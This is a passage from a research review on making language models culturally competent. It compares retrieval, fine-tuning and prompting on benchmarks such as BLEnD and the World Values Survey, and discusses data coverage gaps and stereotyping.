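
For the less familiar culture, the last figure is 0.432 + 0.568 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.70. The same retrieval system therefore adds 10 points for one culture and subtracts 9 for the other, because when a model already answers nearly every question correctly, the passages can fix few errors but can introduce many.

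Similarly, retrieval improved CultRAG's answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made those about the United Kingdom and the United States worse. CultRAG was an entry in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, a competition to answer questions about everyday life around the world. Its developers suggest retrieving passages only when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

### A curated collection compared with web search

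Better coverage should help most with less familiar cultures, and the web covers far more than any curated collection. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues compared the two. Their collection had 468,133 short texts from four sources:

| Source | What the texts contain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | Summaries of Wikipedia articles | 239,376 |
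| Cube | Names of dishes, landmarks and kinds of art | 198,896 |
| CultureBank | Summaries of practices | 22,990 |
| SeeGULL | Stereotypes, labelled as such | 6,871 |

For each question, the software retrieved five texts. In one version of the test, the model received all five. In another, it received only those it had first classified as relevant. The researchers tried both versions with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and OLMo 2 7B, all small models. They tested web search only with Gemini, through a Google service that writes the query, searches the web and adds the text it finds to the prompt.

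The experiment used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions on ten countries from BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge. Gemini did best with web search, and GPT-4o-mini did best with all five texts from the collection. Retrieval did not improve OLMo's results. Across the three models, the best way of using the collection gave 80.5 percent correct answers, which was not significantly better than no retrieval.

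Gemini's results for Ethiopia show the advantage of the web:

| Help given to Gemini | Correct answers about Ethiopia |
|---|---|
| None | 60.3% |
| Curated collection, best version | 62.9% |
| Web search | 74.2% |

One question was about Ethiopia's most popular sports team. On its own, Gemini chose Real Madrid. With web search, it chose the correct option, "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee football club. Some versions that used the collection also answered correctly, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned the club. With the relevance check, the model received only one text, about Ethiopian sport in general. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that this text may have led the model to avoid teams from other countries.

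The collection has large gaps despite its size. About 19 percent of its CultureAtlas entries and 25 percent of its CultureBank entries concern the United States, a country models already have a lot of information about. A text on the right subject can also mislead. One BLEnD question is about the most popular fruit in the UK, with apple, durian, mango and orange as the options. According to a CultureBank summary in the collection, British people particularly like tropical fruit. A search for this question could easily return that summary and make mango look like a good answer.

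Including the answer options in the search query helped slightly when the model checked the texts for relevance, but lowered scores when it received all five texts. BLEnD takes its wrong options from other countries, so a query that includes a wrong option such as "durian" probably finds texts about Southeast Asia, which a relevance check can remove.

Web search also improved Gemini's judgements on NormAd, the stories in which a character follows or breaks a norm. The norms in those stories come from a public website, so some searches may have found the page a question was based on. The curated collection helped GPT-4o-mini when the prompt named only the country, but not when it also named a relevant value. The retrieved texts often matched the country or the situation but not both, and the relevance check only partly solved this.

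Another test, with about 4,600 questions, measured stereotyping. Each question gives one trait of a person, such as being "a fighter", and asks for the person's nationality, with options such as Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. A trait can't reveal anyone's nationality, so the only correct response is that the model is unsure. Gemini without retrieval did best of the combinations tested. With web search, it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that web text can make stereotypes look like facts.

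With the curated collection, by contrast, receiving all five texts reduced stereotyping across the three models compared with no retrieval, at least when the query left out the answer options. The collection contains sentences such as "One stereotype of Japanese is conventional", and the word "stereotype" may have worked as a warning. That would be an advantage of labelled records over ordinary web pages, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

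The researchers also tested whether people would notice a difference in longer texts. They had Gemini write stories set in each of the ten countries, for example about a guest who brings a suitable gift to dinner. Nine people from each country each read 30 stories about their own country and rated how culturally informed each story was from 0 to 4. Ten of the stories were written without retrieval, ten with the collection and ten with web search, and the raters didn't know which were which.

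The ratings showed no significant difference between the three methods (*p* = 0.83). With 90 raters, the study would almost certainly have detected a fairly modest effect, so retrieval probably didn't improve the stories much. Gemini sometimes summarised a story instead of telling it, which lowered the ratings for web search in particular.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. In the published stories about a Mexican family meal, the version without retrieval already includes mole poblano and tequila. Web search adds pan dulce, enchiladas verdes and pozole, but the added dishes don't make the family more believable. Story writing also lets a model choose details it knows and leave out the rest, which it can't do when someone asks about Ethiopia's favourite team.

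### Retrieving the values of similar people

Retrieval can also give a model information about people's values. In *ValuesRAG*, Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025) built a collection of profiles, one for each of the 97,221 respondents in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. A language model summarised each person's answers to 207 questions about values, topic by topic, then condensed these summaries into one paragraph. It wrote a separate paragraph about the person's background, based on 31 items such as country, age, education and social class.

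To predict how someone will answer a new question, the software searches the collection for the 100 background descriptions most similar to that person's. Another model reranks these and keeps three. The prompt contains the person's background, the three profiles and the question, with instructions to work out which respondents are most similar to the person and infer the answer from their values.

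Seo and colleagues tested this on six other surveys. They converted every answer to one of two sides, such as agreement or disagreement, and counted how often the model chose the same side as the real respondent. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Survey respondents | Question only | With the person's background | With background and five example answers | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
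| Europe | 55.7% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| United States | 60.3% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 77.8% |
| China | 40.2% | 48.1% | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| India | 61.1% | 61.6% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Latin America | 42.0% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 50.3% |
| Africa | 39.2% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| Average | 49.7% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 62.0% |

ValuesRAG did best on all six surveys, by 0.8 to 6.7 points. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it averaged 59.8 percent, about 3 points above the best alternative, but giving the model only a description of the person's background worked slightly better on the Latin American survey.

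The example answers were a weak comparison. The idea of adding sample survey answers to the model's input comes from *Self-Alignment* (2024), but Seo and colleagues picked their five at random, so most were probably unrelated to the question. Without the background description, these answers raised GPT-4o mini's average only to 51.2 percent.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because always choosing the more common of two sides on each question is right at least half the time. GPT-4o mini on its own was right less than half the time, and ValuesRAG's 50.3 percent for Latin America is barely above half. Seo and colleagues don't report the most important comparison, which is with always choosing the majority answer in each country. Ziaei found with GPT-4o that such a simple rule can be hard to beat.

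In another experiment, they gave the models a one-paragraph summary of a respondent's own values and asked them to predict that person's answers to 52 questions left out of the summary. GPT-4o mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent when it had only background facts such as the person's age and education. For Gemini, the figures were 65.8 and 65.1 percent. Even a profile of the person's own values was only slightly more useful than the background facts. A single paragraph may leave out the opinion that a question depends on.

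A published example has the same weakness. The question is whether premarital sex is wrong, and the respondent is a married Protestant American man aged 63. One retrieved profile describes a man of the same age who values family, tolerance and political moderation. Another describes a divorced man of 60 with progressive politics. Neither lists sex or marriage among the man's values, so the model still has to infer how these general attitudes apply to the question.

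Retrieving more than three profiles did not improve GPT-4o mini's results. It averaged 60.8 percent with one profile, 62.0 with three, 61.7 with five and 60.7 with ten. Seo and colleagues attribute the decline to less relevant profiles. In practice, finding out who the user is may be a harder problem. The surveys supplied each person's age, education and often religion or income, which people rarely include when they ask a chatbot for advice. A system that guessed these details from a user's name or writing style could guess wrong and retrieve profiles that don't fit the user.

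### Agents that search for themselves

The systems above mostly search once, but an agent can search repeatedly and decide what to look for each time. *Agentic-R* (2026), which concerns search in general, describes the usual loop, in which the model works out what information is missing, writes a query, reads the results and repeats until it has enough to answer. An agent helping Yuki's guest might search for gifts to bring to a Japanese home, learn that the choice of flowers matters, and search again for which ones to avoid. It could also notice that nobody has mentioned where the dinner is.

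Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed cultural datasets and methods and found that retrieval agents are already common. These agents look up recipes, medical texts, poetry and the names of people, places and things, most often to help with translation between cultures.

There is still little evidence that more elaborate retrieval gives better cultural answers. The top-ranked entry for short answers in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* identified the region and intent of each question, retrieved passages about that region and passed them to GPT-5.2-chat. It averaged 59.5 percent, the same as the older GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and no retrieval. The retrieval system led by 10 points in Basque but trailed by 14 in Singaporean Tamil. The competition didn't include GPT-5.2-chat without retrieval, so the scores can't show how much the passages helped. The exact-match scoring may also have penalised correct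 answers taken from a retrieved text.

On multiple-choice questions, plain GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 percent. CultRAG scored 82.7 percent, an entry that adapted its web searches to the place and language scored 82.3 percent, and the system by Tekanlou and colleagues scored 77.0 percent. These comparisons are unfair to retrieval where teams used weaker models. Tekanlou and colleagues, for instance, ran a compressed 14-billion-parameter model and report no results for it without retrieval. Even so, the winning entry scored 94.8 percent by relying on step-by-step reasoning, voting and a debate between three copies of a model.

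Agents can also divide up the work of interpreting what they retrieve. *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends ValuesRAG. Its system retrieves similar survey respondents along with a map of how values relate to each other. Several agents each answer as a person with one of the retrieved sets of values, and another agent weighs their answers, partly by how similar each respondent is to the person in question. The system did better than competing methods on regional surveys with four models. But its information still comes from the World Values Survey, so more agents can't supply opinions on topics the survey doesn't cover.

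Some norms may not be written down anywhere. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) has agents work them out from experience. After each simulated conversation, an agent reviews the transcript and whether its social reputation rose or fell, then revises a short list of the norms it thinks apply. If its reputation fell, it is instructed to identify the expectation it violated and state it as a general rule. In one scenario, the agent meets a logistics director in rural New Zealand, whose culture the researchers represent with three norms from an existing dataset.

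This method could pick up an expectation that no website mentions, and the agent could correct its list when a norm turned out to be wrong. But it relies on other people's reactions, which are easy to misread. If the director turns cold because the agent wasted her time, the agent might conclude that New Zealanders dislike small talk. In a simulation, such a mistake only loses the agent some reputation, but an agent that learned this way from real users would offend them in the process.

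## Choosing between training, retrieval and prompting

A developer who wants a chatbot to give better advice about Jordan can name the country in the prompt, have software look up passages about it, or fine-tune the model on Jordanian data. The best choice depends largely on whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't use it.

### Tests on the same data

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, came closest to comparing the methods directly. They used 261 World Values Survey questions, the majority answer to each in 18 countries, and three models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models five questions from each of the survey's 13 topics to learn from and tested them on the other 196 questions.

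For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on each country's answers to the 65 learning questions, either alone or with reasoning the model had generated to reach them. For the alternative, they had a model condense the same answers into short norms, such as that most Americans believe in life after death, and then put the norms on the relevant topic into the input. In every prompt, including those for the untrained models, they told the model that it had the cultural background of the country in question, so the scores measure what each method adds to cultural prompting. A score of 100 would mean the model always picked the majority's answer.

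| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned with reasoning | Answers in input | Norms in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.2 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 61.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.1 | 64.9 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |

Putting norms in the input worked best for the two larger models, and fine-tuning worked best for the smallest. The researchers also trained the 14B model on reasoning it had written with the norms in its input. This raised its score to 66.9, still below the 68.2 it scored with the norms in its input. Shi and colleagues assume a similar limit for training on CultureBank and treat answers written with the right record in the input as the theoretical upper bound.

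These results don't settle the question. The differences are small, and the researchers trained on only 65 questions per country, in a single pass. The norms also had an advantage because the survey labels each question's topic, so the system didn't have to search for them. A real retrieval system sometimes finds the wrong norms. The smallest model derives from one specialised in mathematics, so its result may not hold for other small models.

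Comparing results from separate papers doesn't settle which method to choose either, because the tests differ too much. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, found that retrieval raised a small model's accuracy on Latin American culture from 60.2 to 93.4 percent. Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026), in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, found a rise from 75.4 to 81.4 percent for their best model. The larger gain doesn't show that the first system was better, because its questions came from the same Wikipedia articles that the software searched, so the answer was always there to find. The Indonesian questions came from an independent test, and the Indonesian system started with a stronger model, which had less to gain.

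Competition rules have a similar effect. In *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, fine-tuning for the task substantially beat the organisers' baselines and was the most common approach. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, prompting and retrieval dominated, but the organisers had barred teams from training on the competition's data.

### What prompting achieves

Cultural prompting takes almost no effort, so training and retrieval are worth using only if they work better. Naming a country in the prompt makes a model more likely to use what it has learned about that country, but it adds no new information. Tao and colleagues found that naming the country brought the GPT-4 models' answers no closer to the survey results for 19 to 29 percent of countries.

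*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for eight newer models and six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance from the countries' scores for seven of the eight models. The distance from the United States fell by 13 percent, although the models already matched it best. The distance from Iran rose by 3.5 percent, and the results for France were much worse than expected. Text about France is plentiful, so a lack of information can't explain every failure.

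Software can search for a better prompt. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the study by Tao and colleagues with DSPy, a program that tries different instructions and keeps those that score best. In most settings, DSPy's prompts brought answers closer to the survey results than handwritten ones did. This method needs survey data to score the prompts, so it can't be used for a population that nobody has surveyed.

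Asking models to reason step by step can make them worse at answering cultural questions. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, it lowered their average score by 3.8 points on a test of Indonesian culture and 4.6 points on one of Arab culture. Most of the models tested were small, though, and the winning multiple-choice entry in *SemEval-2026 Task 7* used step-by-step reasoning.

### Rare facts

Models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appeared in their pretraining text. A small community's wedding customs may appear on only a few web pages, which is too few for a model to learn the customs well. A retrieval system needs just one of those pages, if the search finds it.

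Early research on general knowledge favoured retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues found that retrieval worked better than further training for giving a trained model the contents of a collection of texts. In *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024), Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi found that retrieval outperformed fine-tuning by a large margin on facts about less popular subjects.

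A later experiment shows that the form of the training data matters a great deal. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three models on events of 2024, which had happened after the models' pretraining. The questions had four options, so guessing would get 25 percent right. These are the results for two of the models:

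| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 27.6% | 32.6% |
| Training on the text | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 75.3% |
| Training on questions and answers | 81.3% | 88.4% |

Training on the text itself barely helped, because it teaches a model to continue an article, not to answer questions about it. Training on questions and answers did best, but the comparison favoured it. The researchers trained models on questions that one language model had written about every passage, and tested them on questions that another had written about the same passages. The training therefore covered the events in the test. It also used the same multiple-choice format, whereas the retrieval system had only three examples of it.

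The same approach could work for a database of customs if a developer wrote several questions about each record. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024), which used documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, also found that generated training examples worked much better than the raw text. But the developer would have to know in advance which customs users will ask about, while a search can cover a large collection without any written questions.

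Choosing cultural examples from ordinary training data doesn't seem to add much knowledge. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 474,800 examples that another model had labelled as cultural. Its score on BLEnD, the test of everyday facts, fell by 0.8 points. The data began as 50,000 English prompts, which the researchers had translated into 66 other languages, so it contained far fewer distinct facts than its size suggests.

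### Changing customs and tracing mistakes

Suppose Japanese restaurants began to welcome tips. With retrieval, a developer could replace the old record, and the next answer could use the new one. With fine-tuning, the developer would have to write new examples, retrain the model and check that the old advice no longer appeared in answers about hotels or taxis. The developer could also state the change in a prompt, but the model would have to process it with every question, including those about Brazil, which would be impractical for thousands of corrections.

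Retrieved information is current only if someone keeps the collection up to date. CultureBank's TikTok comments end in August 2023, for example, while a web search can find last week's news. The model may also ignore a correct new passage. *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites evidence that models don't reliably follow supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. A model trained on thousands of warnings against tipping in Japan might repeat them even when given a newer record that contradicts them.

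A search can also return mostly pages about other places. For example, someone in Addis Ababa might ask when to send New Year greetings. The Ethiopian year begins in September, but most pages about New Year concern 1 January. *CORAL* (2026) argues that rewording or translating the query can't solve this problem when the collection lacks the relevant evidence or when globally common sources crowd it out.

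Retrieval makes mistakes easier to trace, because the system can show users the passages it found. Poulenard and colleagues kept a link from each extracted fact to its Wikipedia article. The link shows what the model received, though not whether it relied on it. Fine-tuning spreads the influence of thousands of examples across the same parameters, so a developer usually can't identify the record behind a wrong answer. Prompting has the same problem, since the facts come from pretraining.

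### Tone and unstated norms

Fine-tuning should have an advantage over retrieval for tone and for norms that users don't mention. Retrieval helps only if the system detects that culture matters to a request. If a user in Seoul asks for a short email to a manager, the system may not look up Korean office manners. Fine-tuning changes how likely the model is to use particular words in any answer, so it can affect the email without retrieval.

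The evidence for this advantage is indirect because it comes from different tests with different models. Retrieval didn't make Gemini's stories seem more culturally informed to readers from the countries concerned, while preference tuning on CARE improved answers about manners and daily life.

Another experiment by Sahu and colleagues suggests that training can improve how a model applies norms without teaching it more facts. They labelled each training example with its type of cultural content, place, language, subject and task. They put the labels between the prompt and the answer, and left them out of half the prompts so that the model would learn to infer them. They then compared this model with one trained on the same examples without labels.

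| Test | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (judging behaviour) | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| BBQ (avoiding stereotypes) | 41.3% | 47.3% |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 30.0% | 29.0% |

The labels may have taught the model to consider where a story takes place before judging it. However, Sahu and colleagues added all the labels at once, so the subject and task labels may have contributed as much to the improvement as the culture labels. The score on a general knowledge test also rose, by 2.3 points.

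### Opinions that differ within a country

If a survey already covers a question, looking up the result is the best way to find out how opinion is split. A system that retrieves the table can report, for example, that 60 percent of a population agree and 40 percent disagree, and neither fine-tuning nor prompting can improve on that. Prediction is necessary only for questions the survey didn't cover.

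Training on the full distribution of answers suits such questions better than training on majority answers, although much of the gain comes from learning how survey answers usually spread out. *Aligned but Flattened* found that cultural fine-tuning can also narrow a model's answers. Wang and colleagues counted only the majority's answer as correct, so their comparison doesn't show whether including norms in the input would preserve disagreement any better.

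### Costs

A cultural prompt adds perhaps 20 tokens to each question. Retrieval adds far more, and the developer pays for them with each question. Poulenard and colleagues' system used an average of 2,814 input tokens per question. The input for a million questions would cost about €280 at an assumed price of €0.10 per million tokens, or about €14,000 at €5 per million.

To shorten the input, the researchers also had a model turn the articles into a knowledge graph, a network of short facts that each link two things, such as a dish and the festival where people eat it. Retrieving only the relevant part of this graph cut the input to 875 tokens, but building the graph cost €72. At the lower price, the savings would cover that cost after about 370,000 questions, not counting the training this method needs. The method was also 3.7 points less accurate than retrieving ordinary passages.

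Fine-tuning costs more at the start but doesn't lengthen each question. The computation can be cheap, as with CultureLLM, whose models cost about $6 per culture. Collecting and checking the data usually costs much more. Each update also requires new tests, because training can damage other abilities. When Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the cultural examples alone, its score on a mathematics test fell by 5 points, while its NormAd score rose by only 0.2.

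Developers who serve many cultures also have to decide how many models to train. A single model can mix the cultures up, which *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) calls cross-cultural interference. Separate models for each culture avoid this, but the paper describes them as an ideal case because they work only if the developer knows which culture each task belongs to. For example, a message from a Jordanian student in Berlin may concern Jordan, Germany or both.

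### Combining the methods

The simplest combination is to add retrieval to a model that already has regional training. Kartiyasa and colleagues tested seven models built for Southeast Asian languages on 2,429 questions about eleven Indonesian provinces. For retrieval, they collected about 102,000 passages of cultural facts from Indonesian social science journals and added Indonesian Wikipedia. Retrieval improved all seven models by 5.7 to 10.1 points, despite their regional training. Most of the gain came from Wikipedia, and the journals added 0.3 to 1.5 points.

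They also improved the search by having the model write a hypothetical answer and using it as the query. The answer may be wrong, but it resembles the passages in the collection more than a question does. This helped six of the seven models, by up to 2 points.

Developers can also train a system to use what it retrieves. Poulenard and colleagues left their language model unchanged and trained a small separate module to convert the retrieved part of the graph into a list of numbers. The language model receives these numbers along with the text.

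| Help given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Part of the graph, as text | 73.1% |
| The same text and the trained module | 89.7% |
| Passages from the articles, as text | 93.4% |

The module added 16.6 points without any new facts. Some of this gain probably came from practice with the test's format, because the researchers trained the module on other questions from the same set. Ordinary passages still did better overall, mainly because the graph had lost details from the articles. On food, however, the module scored 93.0 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the passages. The researchers think the graph removed distracting text that shared many words with the question.

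Another option is to train the search model. *RAVENEA* (2025), which tests models on questions about images from different cultures, found that some search models retrieved better documents after training on cultural examples. The training worked best for models originally built to compare images with text, while several models built to generate text got worse.

*Investigating the performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and fine-tuning* (2024) tested older models, including Llama 2, and found that adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model could lower its performance. One possible reason is that training a model to answer from memory also teaches it to rely less on the text in its prompt. Including retrieved passages, some of them irrelevant, in the training examples might prevent this.

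### Whether stronger models still need help

Stronger models need less help with well-documented facts. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, added cultural text most helped small models and those without instruction tuning, while larger instruction-tuned models had modest or mixed results. *RAVENEA* likewise found that retrieval helped small and medium-sized models more than large ones.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Adding norms to the input gained 2.7 points for the 14B model and only 0.4 for the 7B model. The tasks may explain the difference. A passage that states a fact is most useful to a model that doesn't know it. A general norm about religion doesn't directly answer a new survey question, so the model has to reason from it, and stronger models do this better.

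Even strong models lack many local facts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MSQA*, asked 21 models 1,064 factual questions in 11 languages, based on local sources such as regional forums and folklore websites. Three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

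The test exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because its writers revised or replaced some questions that models found easy. Newer models would probably also do better. But the scores show a problem with systems that search only when the model is unsure. Claude Opus 4.7 often declined to answer, which could trigger a search, but GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, so it might rarely trigger one even though more than two in five of its answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues found that retrieval brought only limited and uneven gains on obscure facts.

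Training a model to reason better doesn't necessarily teach it more about culture. Sahu and colleagues examined samples of public training data and found cultural content in 65 percent of the web text used for pretraining, but in only 12 percent of an instruction dataset and under 1 percent of a reasoning dataset. The shares may differ for commercial models, because companies don't publish most of their training data.

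How much help a model needs also varies greatly between places. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt correctly answered 85 percent of the short questions about Singapore in English. It scored 60 percent on Ireland in English and 41 percent in Irish. On Morocco, it scored 43 percent in English and 31 percent in Arabic. The scoring program may have missed some correct answers in languages where words take many forms. In Persian, human judges rated one team's system 18 points higher than the program did. The organisers also suspect that newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, had trained on the older questions, since some entries answered every question about China correctly in Mandarin.

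## Which people and practices the data leave out

Training and retrieval can only add cultural knowledge that someone has collected, and some places are missing from several kinds of data. CultureAtlas, the collection built from Wikipedia, sorts its groups partly by how much material exists about them. *CALM* (2026) gives Laos, Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Serbia as examples of groups with very limited data. Of these, only Serbia took part in the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey, so a developer who lacks texts about the other three can't use that survey instead.

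### Missing countries and languages

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) looked for the countries represented in 13,462 datasets from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. The datasets serve many purposes, such as translation and question answering, and most have nothing to do with culture. Only 2,447 came with explicit evidence of a country. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4 percent of the links between datasets and countries. Of 197 countries, 121 had ten datasets or fewer and 39 had none.

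Some of this gap comes from poor labelling. When contributors searched by hand, including in regional archives and on data-sharing websites, they found datasets for 192 of the 197 countries. But a country may have a collection of translated sentences and nothing for testing a chatbot's safety. In the main archive, 79.2 percent of combinations of country and task had no datasets.

Across all its waves, the World Values Survey has covered almost 120 societies and nearly 95 percent of the world's population, according to its website. Training data usually come from the latest complete wave, which covers 66 countries and territories. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science institute, adds the survey's European sister survey, bringing the total to 92. It includes only eight African countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe.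 It leaves out South Africa, Ghana, Tanzania, Saudi Arabia, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Cambodia and all the small island states of the Pacific.

The survey also leaves out people who don't speak the languages used in the interviews. According to Liu and colleagues, its organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of a population. In India, where 15 percent is more than 200 million people, interviewers used only Hindi, which excludes anyone who speaks only Tamil or Bengali. In Guatemala, Peru and Bolivia they used only Spanish, although millions of people in those countries speak Mayan languages, Quechua or Aymara. Wider coverage is possible, since interviewers in the Philippines worked in seven languages.

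CultureBank's records don't include the commenters' ages or locations, so nobody can directly measure whom it overlooks, but some gaps follow from where the platforms operate. TikTok isn't available in mainland China, and India banned it in June 2020, so people living in the two most populous countries could contribute little to the comments, which date from May 2019 to August 2023. TikTok also attracts more young people than old, and CultureBank includes only comments in English. A Tamil-speaking grandmother in Chennai is therefore unlikely to appear in either CultureBank or the survey, except through descriptions by tourists or younger relatives.

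Developers have to find the gaps in web text before they can fill them. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to label 30.9 billion web documents by region, using clues in their addresses such as a country ending or a language setting. They could assign a region to only 25.6 percent. In a sample of their most confident labels, 41.4 percent matched the region the page itself declared, and 21.9 percent matched the server's location. These can differ for good reasons. For example, an Egyptian recipe site may have a .com address and a server in France. The labels allow rough comparisons between regions, but Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence of who wrote a page or for whom.

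Training on a corpus doesn't reliably close the gap between well-covered and thinly covered customs. Shi and colleagues split their CultureBank test by how many comments supported each record. The DPO version of Mixtral gained 1.8 points on records with 20 comments or fewer and lost 1.5 on those with more than 50. The trained Llama gained 2.6 points on the first group and 4.5 on the second. Only 70 test records had more than 50 comments, so chance may explain some of these differences.

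### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Most researchers identify a culture by its language or its country. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 72.8 percent of the papers in their review used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2 percent used a country or region, and 5 percent used something else. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), an earlier review of 90 papers, found the same pattern and mentions one province-level study.

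Datasets that use language or country as a stand-in for culture make some people hard to place. If a teenager in Berlin has grandparents from Turkey, a dataset organised by language would place her with Turks or Germans, depending on which language she is using. One organised by country would place her with Germans. Neither has a place for customs that developed among Turkish families in Germany, or for someone with one Turkish and one Korean parent. CultureBank can represent such groups, but only if enough people write about them.

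People can also disappear inside an average that includes them. Suppose 70 percent of a country's majority agree with a statement, but only 20 percent of a minority that makes up a twentieth of the population. The national figure is

0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 20 = 67.5 percent,

which is hardly different from the majority's. In a survey of 1,000 people, about 50 would belong to the minority. Even if a researcher looked at them separately, the estimate of 20 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

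A larger sample helps. *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, from the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, reports that South Africa's sample in the new wave of the World Values Survey was roughly three times the usual size because of the country's cultural and demographic diversity. South Africa had missed the previous wave. In the example, tripling the sample would give 150 people from the minority and reduce the margin of error to about 6 points, but it would still include only 15 people from a group that makes up half a percent of the population.

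Researchers have long disputed how much a country's average reveals about its people. In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. One reason is that many borders never matched the groups living there. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues suggest that studying the cultures of professions or social classes may make more sense than studying those of countries.

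In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) reply that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong test. They argue that averaging many people's answers removes random noise and leaves a nation's central tendency.

A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose people's scores on some value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 worldwide, and 20 percent of the variance lies between countries. Country averages then have a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.45, and people within a country have one of √0.8, or 0.89. A survey of 1,000 people can estimate a country's average to within about 0.06, which is precise enough to tell most countries apart. But if one country's average is 0.45 above the world average and another's is 0.45 below it, a randomly chosen person from the first would score higher than one from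 the second only 76 percent of the time, so a chatbot that assumed this order for every such pair of users would be wrong for about 24 percent of them.

Wightman and colleagues tried to explain why some Europeans agree with language models more than others do. A person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 social and demographic traits explained together. Country and traits combined explained 28 to 43 percent, leaving most of the variation unexplained. For most models, country mattered much less on the 21 questions about basic values such as security and tradition, so its influence on the full set of questions may partly reflect national politics and media.

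### How a fact about a group becomes a stereotype

One CultureBank record describes Norwegians as eating sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement score of 0.8. Many Norwegian families follow this custom, and a visitor might like to know about it. The statement becomes a stereotype when a chatbot applies it to a particular Norwegian and ignores other information it has about that person.

Suppose 80 of every 100 Norwegian families keep the custom. If 10 percent of them ask a chatbot for weekday sweet ideas, and 60 percent of the other families do, then eight families with the custom and twelve without it would ask. Most families who ask would not keep the custom, even though most Norwegian families do, so a good answer would treat the question as evidence that the family asking doesn't keep it.

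*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that one model adapted its advice to the country users declared, whatever language they wrote in. A user who mentions India only to explain a visa problem might therefore get advice that gives more weight to their family's wishes.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in seven models. The models predicted how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents had answered 55 questions. They received no information about the respondent in one condition, a profile with details such as age, education, occupation and continent in another, and a conversation about careers or investments in a third. Other models had written the conversations to fit the profiles.

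The match in the table is the average correlation between a model's answers and the person's. The last two columns show how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's demographic group. The answers of another person chosen at random from the same group are closer about half the time.

| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, conversation |
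|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
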